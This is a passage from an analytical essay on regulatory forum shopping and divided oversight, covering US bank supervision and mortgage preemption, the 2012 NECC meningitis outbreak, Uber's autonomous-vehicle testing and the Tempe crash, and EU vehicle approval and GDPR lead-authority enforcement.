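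Local unemployment had the largest effect. When it rose by one standard deviation, the gap between state and federal examiners widened by about 50 percent. A state official who cracks down on a bank in a recession risks local jobs and credit, while much of the cost of a failure falls on a national deposit insurance fund. State examiners were also more lenient where their departments spent less on training or had fewer experienced staff. The evidence did not support corruption as an explanation. Nor did it support the idea that examiners were lenient in the hope of a job at a bank, since those in the more lenient states were less likely to move into finance.

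The finding covers only state-chartered banks, most of them small, which limits what it can explain about the crisis. The study left out national banks, which numbered 1,333 when the draft appeared, because only the OCC examines them, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* The main results therefore don't show how strict the OCC or the OTS was compared with the states. Few banks in the sample shopped for a supervisor. Charter switches and relocations were fairly rare and were unrelated to which agency was in charge at the time.

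### Mortgages after the 2004 rule

In mortgage lending, by contrast, states had written the stricter laws, and a federal agency had lifted them for national banks. States were probably stricter because families facing foreclosure voted there, while a national bank's headquarters and most of its jobs might be elsewhere. State officials therefore risked less by being hard on a national bank than on a small local one.

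In *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws*, Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2012) studied how the 2004 rule affected mortgages. Only some states had strong laws, and within a state the rule freed some lenders but not others. If preemption mattered, national banks' loans in states where the OCC had exempted them from a strict law should have deteriorated more than other lenders' loans in those states, and more than national banks' loans in states without such a law. A general collapse of lending standards would affect all these groups, so the comparison largely removes its effect.

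*The Preemption Effect* (2010), the same team's earlier report on this work, concluded that foreclosures and risky lending increased as a direct result of the OCC's action, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Columbia Law School study finds*. Roberto Quercia told the outlet that lenders given "a regulatory free pass" will take advantage of it.

National banks increased their share of subprime lending (loans to borrowers with poor credit) between 2004 and 2007, according to figures from an earlier, descriptive phase of the research. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Allowing national banks to ignore state lending laws encouraged risky lending* reports that their share rose most, from 9 to 20 percent, in states whose stricter laws had bound them until 2004. The Center is an advocacy group that campaigns against predatory lending, and its figures don't show whether defaults rose.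 National banks also gained share in other states, so the useful evidence is that they gained most where the rule had changed most.

*Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2015) also relies on the same pattern, to test whether easier credit can by itself cause a boom and a crash in house prices. The test required a change in lending that did not simply follow local demand. The paper uses the 2004 rule, which should have increased the supply of credit most in counties where national banks had a large share of the market and the state had a law for it to displace.

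### Bad loans from lenders that stayed under state law

Lenders other than national banks made 80 percent of subprime loans in the states where national banks' share grew most. Some were federal thrifts, which also benefited from preemption. Many were mortgage companies with state licences, such as New Century and Ameriquest, two of the biggest subprime lenders. The OCC's rule did not exempt these companies from state law, so states had the legal power to stop them but often did not use it in time.

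The Federal Reserve could also have acted, because since 1994 it had had the power to write rules against unfair mortgage lending for all lenders, whatever their charter. It did not issue broad rules until 2008. Investors were buying securities made from almost any mortgage, rating agencies approved them, and nearly everyone expected house prices to keep rising. None of this depended on the split between state and federal supervisors.

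A single strong supervisor could also be lenient. CSBS quotes FDIC board minutes from November 2008, when the government was about to rescue Citigroup. The OCC had rated the bank's liquidity, its ability to meet demands for cash, at 3 out of 5. Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC, asked how the OCC could justify that rating when it was close to having to shut Citigroup's national banks. The Comptroller answered that the OCC had factored in the expected effect of the rescue. CSBS, which represents state supervisors, had an obvious interest in embarrassing federal ones, but the minutes are an official record.

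Divided supervision was therefore at most a contributing cause of the crisis. The evidence supports the narrower claim that preemption made national banks' lending riskier in states that had tried to restrain it. Preemption also removed a second check on those banks. A state could correct its own mistake if it had underestimated the risks at New Century, but it had no power to act on a problem it correctly saw at a national bank.

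### What Congress repaired in 2010

Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It abolished the OTS and moved supervision of federal thrifts to the OCC, so a lender could no longer repeat Countrywide's move. Courts must now apply the same preemption test to thrifts as to national banks, which ended the thrift charter's legal advantage. The act also generally bars banks under a serious enforcement order from switching between state and national charters to escape it.

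The Act also reversed *Watters* for subsidiaries, which must again obey state law even if a national bank owns them. For the banks themselves, Congress wrote the *Barnett* test into the statute. State consumer finance laws are also preempted if they discriminate against national banks or if another federal law displaces them. The OCC must decide preemption case by case, based on substantial evidence. Courts are to give its conclusions weight according to how thorough and well reasoned they are.

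Congress gave a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, authority over mortgage companies as well as the largest banks, and set minimum standards for home loans by all kinds of lender. This addressed the problem the states' critics had stressed, because a lender could no longer avoid federal consumer supervision simply by not being a bank.

Congress still let banks choose their charter, and it kept the fees and the alternating examinations. Agarwal and colleagues observed that most post-crisis reforms concerned which activities to regulate, and that the dual structure of supervision received less attention.

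### Escrow accounts and the return of broad preemption

The new test did not settle how far federal law displaces state law. New York requires mortgage lenders to pay at least 2 percent interest on money they hold in escrow for property taxes and insurance. Bank of America, a national bank, refused, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, sided with it. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024) the Supreme Court unanimously set that decision aside, but did not decide whether federal law displaced New York's. It told the lower court to make a "nuanced comparative analysis" of how much the law interferes with national banks, using the state laws in the Court's earlier banking cases for comparison.

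Appeals courts have since done so and disagreed. In 2025 the First and Ninth Circuits both held that national banks must obey state escrow laws. On 5 May 2026 the Second Circuit again ruled for Bank of America, this time over a dissent, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second Circuit reaffirms preemption of New York's mortgage escrow interest law* (2026) reports. Judge Pérez noted that another federal statute requires lenders to pay interest on some escrow accounts as state law prescribes, which suggested to her that Congress saw no basic conflict between such laws and national banks' powers, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Second Circuit on Remand in Cantero* (2026). The OCC answers that the statute covers many kinds of lender and that its reference to state law concerns those that states regulate.

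Ten days after the ruling, the OCC issued two rules, which took effect on 18 June. Under the first, a national bank's power to offer escrow accounts includes deciding whether to pay interest on them. In the second, the OCC concludes that federal law preempts the escrow laws of New York and thirteen other states and territories because they restrict this freedom. The OCC rejected the suggestion that it should have to show financial harm to banks, because preemption would then depend on a bank's size and on economic conditions. Supporters of the rules offered evidence on prices, including a study of Iowa, which had repealed its own escrow law. The study found that lenders there had recovered most of the interest from borrowers through higher fees.

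The OCC says it judged one type of law on its merits, as Dodd-Frank requires. But if the agency can first define a freedom as a federal power and then find that state laws conflict with it, the case-by-case test restrains the agency much less than Congress seems to have intended. Critics quoted in *OCC preemption moves could be headed for Supreme Court* (Sanneh, 2026) accuse the OCC of reviving the approach that Congress cut back after the crisis. The OCC also says the rules support the Trump administration's wider campaign against state laws that the administration considers harmful to the national economy.

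Ten states asked a federal court in August 2026 to block the rules (Finkelstein, 2026, *States sue OCC over mortgage escrow interest pre-emption*). They sued in Portland, Oregon, in the Ninth Circuit, where precedent favours them. The OCC has tried to have the case dismissed or moved (Law360, *States Rip OCC's 'Beltway-Centric' Bid To Move Escrow Suit*). By early October, the Supreme Court had asked for the administration's views on whether it should hear the escrow cases (Law360, *Justices Seek Trump Admin's Views In Escrow-Interest Fight*). Meanwhile, a national bank in Rhode Island faces an appeals court ruling that it must pay escrow interest under state law and a later federal rule that it need not.

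## Drug compounding and self-driving cars between state and federal rules, 2012 to 2018

American bank supervisors differed in strictness, but each knew which banks it oversaw. In drug compounding and self-driving cars, firms began doing things that did not fit the usual division of responsibilities between state and federal regulators. People died in both cases, and investigators later reconstructed what each level of government had known and done.

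### A pharmacy that worked like a factory

Compounding means mixing a drug for a particular patient, such as someone allergic to an ingredient in the mass-produced version. States license pharmacies and oversee compounding, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new drugs and regulates their manufacturers. The FDA considers compounded drugs to be new drugs, but it accepts that a pharmacist cannot seek federal approval for every patient's mixture.

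The New England Compounding Center (NECC), in Framingham, Massachusetts, received a state pharmacy licence in 1998. State law required a prescription for an individual patient for each dose. According to *The New England Compounding Center and the Meningitis Outbreak of 2012* (2012), a staff report by the Senate's health committee (HELP), NECC appears to have shipped batches without such prescriptions, or under false names, from the beginning. One customer complained in 2004 that the company had suggested putting a staff member's name on the form. NECC eventually held licences to ship drugs to at least 45 states.

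Hospitals were a ready market for compounded drugs. *Drug Compounding* (2013), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal agencies, cites a survey in which 92 percent of hospitals used sterile compounded drugs. Of those hospitals, 77 percent bought some from an outside pharmacy.

### Why each regulator could leave NECC to the other

Congress had tried to settle the FDA's role in 1997 by exempting drugs compounded for an identified patient from federal approval, manufacturing standards and some labelling rules, provided that the pharmacy did not advertise them. In 2001 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, held that the advertising ban violated free speech and that the whole provision was therefore invalid. The Supreme Court agreed about the advertising in 2002 but did not say whether the rest was still valid. In 2005 another appeals court,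 the Fifth Circuit, decided that it was. The FDA therefore applied one set of rules in the western states and another in Texas and its neighbours, and it consulted both elsewhere, including in Massachusetts.

The FDA's power to inspect was also limited, because pharmacies that complied with state law could keep their records from federal inspectors. Compounders used this exemption to refuse entry, and between 2002 and 2012 the agency needed 11 warrants to inspect them, nearly half of all the inspection warrants it obtained in those years.

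State and federal officials met to discuss NECC on 5 February 2003. According to the FDA's memo of the discussion, *February 5, 2003 Meeting with Massachusetts Board of Pharmacy* (Joyce and Lookabaugh, 2003), they decided that the company was a compounder rather than a manufacturer and that the state was better placed to act. The FDA could seize a bad batch, but that would not necessarily correct the practices that had produced it. The Massachusetts pharmacy board could suspend or revoke NECC's licence, but it could not impose fines or embargo drugs, and it could demand records only if it had cause.

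After this meeting, the board had less reason than the FDA to doubt that NECC was its responsibility. But NECC kept growing, and nobody had agreed how large a pharmacy could get before it became a manufacturer. Ten years later, GAO still found no consensus on whether making drugs in bulk without prescriptions and selling them across state lines counted as pharmacy or manufacturing. A state official who saw a company doing this could reasonably think the FDA was now responsible for it, while the FDA still deferred to the states on anything that counted as pharmacy.

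In 2006, NECC's owners opened a second, far larger company, Ameridose, which made drugs in batches for hospitals and registered with both the FDA and the state board. Some states assumed that the FDA was overseeing compounders on its list of manufacturers, but the FDA did not inspect such firms for compliance with its manufacturing standards because they made no FDA-approved drugs. Ameridose's case was closer to a true jurisdictional gap than NECC's, although the FDA did inspect Ameridose in 2008 and found serious problems. FDA staff recommended a warning letter, but the agency never sent one.

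### What officials knew before 2012

Both authorities had inspected NECC together in April 2002, after a doctor reported that as many as five patients had fallen ill following its steroid injections. That summer at least two more patients went to hospital with meningitis-like symptoms. The suspected cause was methylprednisolone acetate, the NECC steroid that also caused the later outbreak. FDA tests found bacteria in 5 of 16 unused vials. Five days after the February 2003 meeting, the FDA's inspectors recommended that Massachusetts stop NECC from manufacturing until it could make its products reliably. They wrote that the FDA should seek a court order if the state was unwilling.

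The state took until September 2004 to propose a public reprimand and three years' probation. NECC's lawyer asked for a private settlement, saying a public one would lead other states to investigate and the costs would be "devastating". The board refused, but in January 2006 it approved a weaker agreement negotiated by state lawyers. NECC's probation was suspended and kept confidential under the agreement, and no report went to the national association of pharmacy boards. Officials could not explain the change when legislators asked after the outbreak, according to the Worcester Business Journal's *State Officials Sift For Answers At NECC Hearing* (2012).

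The agreement required an outside auditor to inspect NECC. The auditor first found holes in workers' gloves and no rules on hand washing, but by April 2006 it reported that the company largely complied. Six days later, a jury in a separate case convicted the auditing firm's chief executive and chief compliance officer of fraud.

The FDA sent NECC a warning letter in December 2006, more than two years after the inspection that prompted it. The company replied the next month. In October 2008 the agency wrote again, promising to check NECC's practices at a future inspection, but it did not inspect the company again until people were dying.

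Other states had no authority over a plant in Massachusetts, though they could act against its sales. In 2011 Colorado ordered NECC to stop supplying drugs in the state without individual prescriptions. The FDA received a copy of the order but apparently did not pass it on to Massachusetts. In July 2012, while NECC was making the contaminated steroid, Colorado inspectors found more of the company's stock at another hospital. They sent photographs to the director of the Massachusetts board, but the board's staff did nothing.

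### The outbreak and the argument about power

Health officials in Tennessee and at the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention identified the outbreak in September 2012. NECC had made more than 17,000 doses in the three contaminated lots and shipped the steroid to 23 states. By 1 July 2013, 749 people had developed fungal meningitis or other infections, and 61 of them had died.

The FDA told Congress that it needed clearer powers. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, answered that the agency had already asserted in its own warning letters the authority it now claimed to lack. Pharmaceutical Processing World reported that Republicans on the House subcommittee investigating the outbreak also thought the FDA should have closed NECC. GAO found that the agency's authority was unclear, which gave the FDA some support, according to RAPS (2013), a professional body for regulatory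 specialists.

Both sides had a point, but the critics had the stronger case on NECC itself. The court rulings complicated the FDA's power over compounding in general, but nobody disputed its authority over adulterated drugs, and its inspectors had entered NECC repeatedly. Massachusetts could have revoked the licence at any time, so each authority had enough power to stop the company. Dividing responsibility did harm because it gave each a respectable reason to wait for the other and let information from one state go unused in another. The Senate staff blamed "bureaucratic inertia", which can also affect a single regulator.

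Like state bank examiners, the Massachusetts board may also have had too little at stake, because many of NECC's patients and many of the people who complained lived in other states.

### The Drug Quality and Security Act

Before the outbreak, the law had two categories, pharmacies and manufacturers. The FDA proposed a third, for firms that made sterile drugs before receiving a prescription or without one and shipped them across state lines. Any firm that did this would have come under federal supervision. A Senate committee approved a broadly similar bill in June 2013.

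The Drug Quality and Security Act, which Congress passed that November, created a voluntary third category. A compounder that registers as an "outsourcing facility" may sell sterile drugs in bulk without individual prescriptions, but it must meet federal manufacturing standards, accept FDA inspections and report what it makes. A pharmacy that does not register remains mainly under state supervision and must have a prescription for each patient. The Act also removed the unconstitutional advertising rules, so the rest of the 1997 provision now applies in every state.

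Registration is formally voluntary, but a firm that sells in bulk without it breaks federal law, and hospitals can insist on buying from registered suppliers. The arrangement works best with firms that want to comply. NECC was already breaking a state rule on prescriptions and using false names to hide it. A similar company today could stay unregistered, claim to be an ordinary pharmacy and avoid routine federal inspection until somebody complained.

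By April 2016 only 59 firms had registered as outsourcing facilities, and 40 of them had not filed some or all of their required reports. As a result, federal auditors could not work out how much the registered firms were producing in total, or what. An industry group had estimated in 2013 that about 3,000 specialised pharmacies made sterile drugs, but most of the difference need not reflect evasion, because a pharmacy that fills individual prescriptions has no duty to register. The missing reports are more worrying, because those 40 firms had volunteered for federal supervision and still did not give the FDA all the required information.

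### Uber's move to Arizona

Unlike NECC, Uber changed location. In December 2016 it began carrying passengers in San Francisco in Volvos fitted with its self-driving system. California had required a permit for testing autonomous vehicles since 2014, and Uber did not have one. It argued that its cars were not legally autonomous because an employee had to sit in the driver's seat and watch the road.

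The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Its director offered to help Uber apply for a permit, the Los Angeles Times (2016) reported. Uber instead trucked the cars to Arizona the next day, according to KQED's *Uber Pulls Self-Driving Cars From S.F. Streets, Sends Them to Arizona*. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed them with "open arms and wide open roads" and accused California of holding back innovation, as quoted in Automotive Fleet's *Uber Ends Self-Driving Pilot in San Francisco* (2016).

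Uber's handling of its self-driving test cars is a clear case of forum shopping. The company tried to put the cars in a different legal category, and when that failed, it moved them to a state with lighter rules. The move cost little because test cars are easier to relocate than a laboratory.

But Uber soon returned to California and easily met the permit requirement it had left the state to avoid. It received a permit on 8 March 2017, about a week after announcing that it would apply, Fortune (2017) reported. According to KQED's *Now, Was That So Hard?*, the permit covered two Volvos, and the DMV approved 48 people as backup drivers.

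### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's Volvos struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

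The car was travelling at 45 miles per hour when its sensors detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It never predicted her path correctly, partly because it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could lessen a crash but not prevent it, and to rely on the human operator instead. The operator was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show, until about a second before the impact.

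The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving, partly because of concerns about radar interference. In autumn 2017, the company had also removed the second employee from each test car. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, even though those checks had caught 18 people breaking its phone policy in under a year. It had no safety division, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager.

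The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing causes. It also cited, as further factors, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transportation department's "insufficient oversight" of testing. The board did not include federal regulators among the causes, but it criticised them at length.

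### Two regulators with different halves of the problem

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, traditionally regulates vehicle safety, while states regulate drivers. A test car that drives itself under human supervision complicates this division, because its safety depends on how well the computer and the person share the driving.

NHTSA had set no standards for automated driving and had only asked developers to submit safety self-assessments, which it did not evaluate. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had submitted one, while California had issued 62 permits for testing with a driver. Switching off the Volvo's emergency braking broke no federal standard either, because NHTSA did not require cars to have it.

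Arizona had even fewer requirements. Under an order the governor signed in March 2018, companies testing empty cars had to declare that they met some basic conditions, though the state had no process for checking. Companies with a person in the car only had to obey ordinary traffic law. Uber always had someone in the car, so it never filed anything with the state.

Arizona and NHTSA both had the legal power to act. Arizona could have required a permit, as California did, and NHTSA could have written standards. The NTSB found that each regulator's inaction made the other's worse. States had no good tool for judging a developer's testing without federal assessments, and nobody had to judge it at all in a state that had no rules. In November 2019, other companies could still test in Arizona the same way Uber had.

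### Whether a California permit would have prevented the crash

Uber had a valid California permit on the night of the crash that killed Herzberg, which is the main reason to doubt that she died because Uber escaped California's rules. The permit did not expire until 31 March, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). California had examined and approved Uber's application. The company had been testing about 20 Volvos of the same type there, Automotive Fleet reported.

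California's permit conditions would probably not have changed much in Tempe. The state required earlier testing in controlled conditions and trained operators who actively monitored the car. Uber's operator had at least three weeks of training, including practice with dummies that crossed in front of the car, and the company banned phones. Uber met much of what California required on paper, and its failure was not checking whether its operators followed instructions. The NTSB's account of the California rules mentions no requirement for a second employee or for live monitoring of the driver.

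California did require companies to report disengagements each year, meaning how often a human or the system itself ended automated driving. Officials might have learned from such figures how immature Uber's system was. In March 2017 its cars in Arizona needed human help roughly once a mile, according to company data in BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. But new permit holders did not have to file their first report for a long time, and Uber's California figures appeared only in February 2019, eleven months after the crash. Verdict reported that they showed about 2.5 interventions per mile.

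Even if the figures had been reported promptly, they would have been hard to interpret. Waymo (2019), Google's sister company, reported one disengagement per 11,017 miles in California in 2018. Google's earlier reports left out the many routine occasions when a driver took over, so its numbers did not measure the same thing as Uber's internal ones. The NTSB also cites a criticism that counting disengagements rewards a company for letting its system stay in control longer than is safe.

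Pennsylvania's guidance would have been more likely to help. It calls for a second person in the car, or extra training for a single operator, at speeds above 25 miles per hour. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so a second person watching the road could well have saved Herzberg. But Pennsylvania issued the guidance in July 2018, largely in response to her death, and compliance is voluntary.

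Arizona's leniency may still have mattered indirectly. Uber based 40 test cars and 254 operators in Tempe, about twice as many cars as it was testing in California, and more driving meant more chances for an accident. A state that reviewed applications seriously might also have asked how Uber knew its operators were watching the road. The NTSB wanted Arizona to review applications this way, although it acknowledged that no comprehensive study had tested whether such state rules make testing safer.

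### The developers that stayed in California

Few developers seem to have left California because of its permit requirement. The start-ups Zoox and Drive.ai began testing there in 2016, the year Uber refused to apply, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo and General Motors' Cruise kept testing and reporting in the state. In 2020 Cruise drove more than 770,000 miles there and Waymo nearly 629,000, according to The Robot Report. Aurora, which bought Uber's self-driving unit that December, also held a California permit.

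Companies could test in both states at once, however. Uber did, and Waymo ran cars around Phoenix as well as in California. The permit count shows that California's rules did not drive developers out, but it does not measure how much testing they did elsewhere because of those rules. A company could keep its engineers and some of its cars in California and do its riskier driving in Arizona, which the California reports would not cover.

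The NTSB asked NHTSA to make the safety assessments mandatory and to evaluate them. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but reports made after a crash do not replace a review of how a company plans to test.

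## Choosing a national authority inside the EU, 2015 to 2026

Uber moved its test cars to a state with lighter rules, but a firm in the European Union often faces the same rules in every member state because EU law sets them. National authorities do most of the enforcing, though, and the firm can sometimes choose which one it deals with. Carmakers, technology companies and crypto-asset firms have all had this choice. The EU has mostly let them keep it, and has tried to make it matter less by letting other governments or EU bodies check the chosen authority's work.

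### Cars approved in one country and sold in all

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the EU, a national authority must certify that it meets common safety and emission standards. This certification, called type approval, is valid in every member state. The carmaker can apply in any of them, even one where it has no factory. It pays a laboratory, known as a technical service, to do the testing. A strict authority or laboratory could therefore lose business, much as an American state banking department could lose a bank.

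In September 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. EU law already banned such software, known as a defeat device, yet Volkswagen had sold millions of these cars in Europe with valid approvals.

Volkswagen's home authority, in Germany, had approved many of the cars. Luxembourg, which has no large carmaker, had approved some made by Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi. Neither authority noticed the software, so the scandal is weak evidence that a manufacturer gained by applying abroad. A more basic weakness was that both authorities relied on laboratory tests before a model went on sale and seldom checked the cars afterwards.

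The system also made mistakes hard to correct. Until the EU changed the rules, only the authority that had approved a car could order a recall or penalise its maker for breaking the approval rules, according to Just Auto's *EU regulation on vehicle approval starts*. To take either step, officials would have had to admit that their own agency had approved an illegal car. In 2016 German officials accused Fiat Chrysler of illegally reducing emission controls in diesel cars that Italy had approved. Italian officials disagreed, and Germany could not withdraw the approval.

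The European Commission, the EU's executive, had already concluded in 2013, before the Volkswagen scandal, that the approval system basically worked but needed rules on checking vehicles already on the market, according to the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018). It proposed that regulation only in 2016, after the scandal. The new rules took effect on 1 September 2020, according to Autovista24's *New EU regulation on vehicle type approval and checks comes into effect* (2020).

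Each member state must now test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there, with a minimum of five a year, according to the European Parliament. A country with two million new registrations would have to test only 50, but these can include cars approved in another country, so a manufacturer can no longer expect to deal only with the authority it chose. Manufacturers must also give outside testers access to a car's software protocols, according to legalblog.ie's *Surveillance Vehicles [EU]*. This access should make a defeat device easier to find.

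The European Commission can test cars itself and fine a manufacturer or importer up to €30,000 per non-compliant car, according to the Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars*. The fine for a model that had sold 100,000 cars could reach €3 billion. The Commission can also order recalls throughout the EU. Autovista24's *European Commission gains greater authority over approval of new car models* (2018) compared these powers to those of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which had exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Manufacturers can still choose where to apply for approval, but they benefit less from choosing a lenient authority if officials elsewhere can reopen its decisions.

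### How the lead authority procedure works

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, sets common rules on personal data for national regulators to enforce. Under its "one-stop shop" system, a company's lead regulator depends on where it puts its European headquarters.

Suppose a woman in Madrid complains to the Spanish regulator about a social network with its European head office in Dublin. The regulator first checks whether the case is cross-border, meaning that the company handles the data through offices in several member states, or through one office but with substantial effects on people in several. It then identifies the company's main establishment, which is normally its central administration in the EU, unless another EU office makes the decisions about personal data. Here the main establishment is in Dublin, so the Spanish regulator passes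 the complaint to the Irish one, which takes the lead.

The Irish regulator investigates and may settle the complaint if both sides agree. Otherwise it drafts a decision and sends it to the other regulators concerned, which have four weeks to object. It can revise the draft to satisfy them. If it refuses, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, made up mainly of the heads of the national regulators, which can overrule the Irish regulator by a binding vote. The Irish regulator then issues a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

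The other regulators keep some powers, which the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, lists in a judgment about OpenAI. They may handle a case that concerns only an office in their own country or substantially affects only people there. They may also take provisional measures when they see an urgent need, or act if the lead authority declines a case.

### Ireland's record

Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and many other American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for a large share of the internet services that Europeans use. The best-known of these companies chose Ireland well before the GDPR introduced lead authorities in 2018, so taxes explain their arrival better than lenient privacy enforcement does. A lenient regulator could still give them a reason to stay, and the DPC's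 critics see forum shopping. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*, a trade-press account, attributes Ireland's position to deliberate corporate structuring and mentions the country's corporate taxes.

The DPC received 16,160 new cases of all kinds in 2025, 45 percent more than in 2024, and concluded 11,734, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It had 295 staff at the end of the year and a budget of about €29 million. Much of its work does not involve large technology companies. The most common complaint is that an employer, business or public body has not properly answered someone's request for their own data.

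By the end of 2024 the DPC had concluded 82 percent of the cross-border complaints it had received as lead authority since 2018, according to *Ireland's Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 annual report* (2025). It concluded another 208 in 2025, up from 145. Of these, 163 ended in an amicable settlement and six in a decision, according to Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report 2025* (2026). The DPC considers a settlement often the best result for the complainant, who may only want an account deleted. But a settlement with one user usually doesn't establish whether the company treated its other users unlawfully.

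Some complaints have taken many years. In January 2025 the EU's General Court held that the DPC had to investigate a complaint it had declined to pursue about Meta's use of sensitive data. The complaint dated from 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply.

Other regulators have also forced Ireland to be stricter. Several, including those of Germany, France and Italy, objected to its draft decision on whether WhatsApp had told users enough about what it did with their data. The DPC would not accept the objections, so the Board ruled on them and required a much larger fine than the DPC had proposed. The DPC fined WhatsApp €225 million in August 2021. In 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Its draft decision had included no fine, but the Board required one.

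The Board did not overrule any national authority this way in 2024 or 2025 and sees this as a sign of growing consensus, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. National regulators ran 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures in 2025, and 572 led to final decisions. The absence of disputes may mean that Ireland now writes drafts other regulators can accept, or that they have become less willing to spend months on an objection.

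Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, including €530 million on TikTok in 2025 for transferring users' data to China. The privacy group noyb, which brings many of the complaints, said in September 2025 that the DPC had collected only 0.6 percent of its fines. That figure is weaker evidence of the regulator's attitude than it seems, because Irish courts must confirm a fine before the state can collect it, and companies have appealed against most of the total. Even so, a company can postpone the cost of a violation for years.

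The Irish treasury funds the DPC and receives the fines, so the DPC lacks the financial motive that might have made American state bank examiners lenient. But Ireland has a stake in keeping the companies, which pay taxes and employ people there. Critics also object to the 2025 appointment of Niamh Sweeney, who had spent nearly eight years at Meta, as the DPC's third commissioner. None of this proves that the DPC has been lenient, but it makes the Board's power to overrule the DPC more important.

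A company might not face tougher enforcement outside Ireland. Portugal's regulator opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines, totalling €47,000. Across the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area, only 1.3 percent of GDPR cases led to a fine between 2018 and 2023. A weakness in Ireland's regulator matters more because so many users, in every member state, depend on it.

### What Ireland says it achieves without fines

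The main defence of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is that it changes companies' behaviour before they do harm. In September 2026 it published a report on its supervision of AI products since 2021, which described a sharp increase in its dealings with AI companies (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The DPC said this work had significantly improved compliance (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*).

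A more specific example followed on 4 December. Several companies had planned to train AI models on private messages that their AI agents could read when users connected the agents to email or messaging accounts. The people corresponding with those users would probably never have known. The companies dropped the plan after the Data Protection Commission (DPC) told them it would violate the GDPR, according to the *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026).

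If the companies keep their commitments, this is a better result than a fine five years later. A single regulator could also secure it for the whole EU at once, which is how the one-stop shop should work. But the DPC did not name the companies or publish their commitments, so outsiders cannot easily tell how firm the plans were or check that they were dropped. The DPC has also opened formal cases, including a 2025 inquiry into the social network X's use of Europeans' data to train generative AI.

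EU lawmakers have focused on reducing the delays. A new procedural regulation, in force since 1 January 2026, aims to speed up cross-border cases by harmonising how national regulators handle them (McCann FitzGerald, *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*). It sets common criteria for accepting complaints, which had varied by country, and deadlines that depend on how complex an investigation is (MediaLaws, *New EU Procedural Rules for Cross-Border Cases*). It also creates a quicker way to resolve simple complaints.

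The regulation covers only cases that begin after 2 April 2027, according to Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*, so it will not speed up those already waiting in Dublin. It does not change how the lead authority is chosen, but that authority will have less freedom to delay a case.

### How OpenAI's case left Italy

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so it had no lead authority and any national regulator could act against it. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Italian regulator, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April but ordered changes, including a campaign in the Italian media to inform the public.

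OpenAI had formed an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and Ireland's DPC formally recognised it as the company's European establishment on 15 February 2024. By then Italy's Garante had been running formal proceedings for about three weeks. Other regulators with open cases against OpenAI sent their files to the DPC. The Garante sent only the files on violations it regarded as continuing and kept those on violations it regarded as finished.

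In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The regulator had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and failed to inform people properly, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. On 18 March 2026 the Rome court annulled the whole decision on the first ground alone, that the Garante had lost its authority over the case. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

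The judge relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board. Under that opinion, if a company sets up its first EU establishment during an investigation, the case must pass to the regulator in that country, unless the original regulator has already made a final decision. The Garante replied that the opinion concerned continuing violations, while its own case was about finished ones. But the Board had written only that the issue arises "mainly" with continuing violations. The judge also thought it would be backwards to examine the violations in detail just to find out which regulator had the power to examine them.

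*Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal commentary on the judgment, argues that the ruling could leave some conduct beyond any regulator's reach. The DPC's authority comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, which did not exist when the company launched ChatGPT. If Italy can no longer punish what OpenAI did before it had that establishment, and the DPC cannot either, no regulator can. The commentary therefore suggests that the EU's Court of Justice may need to settle the question.

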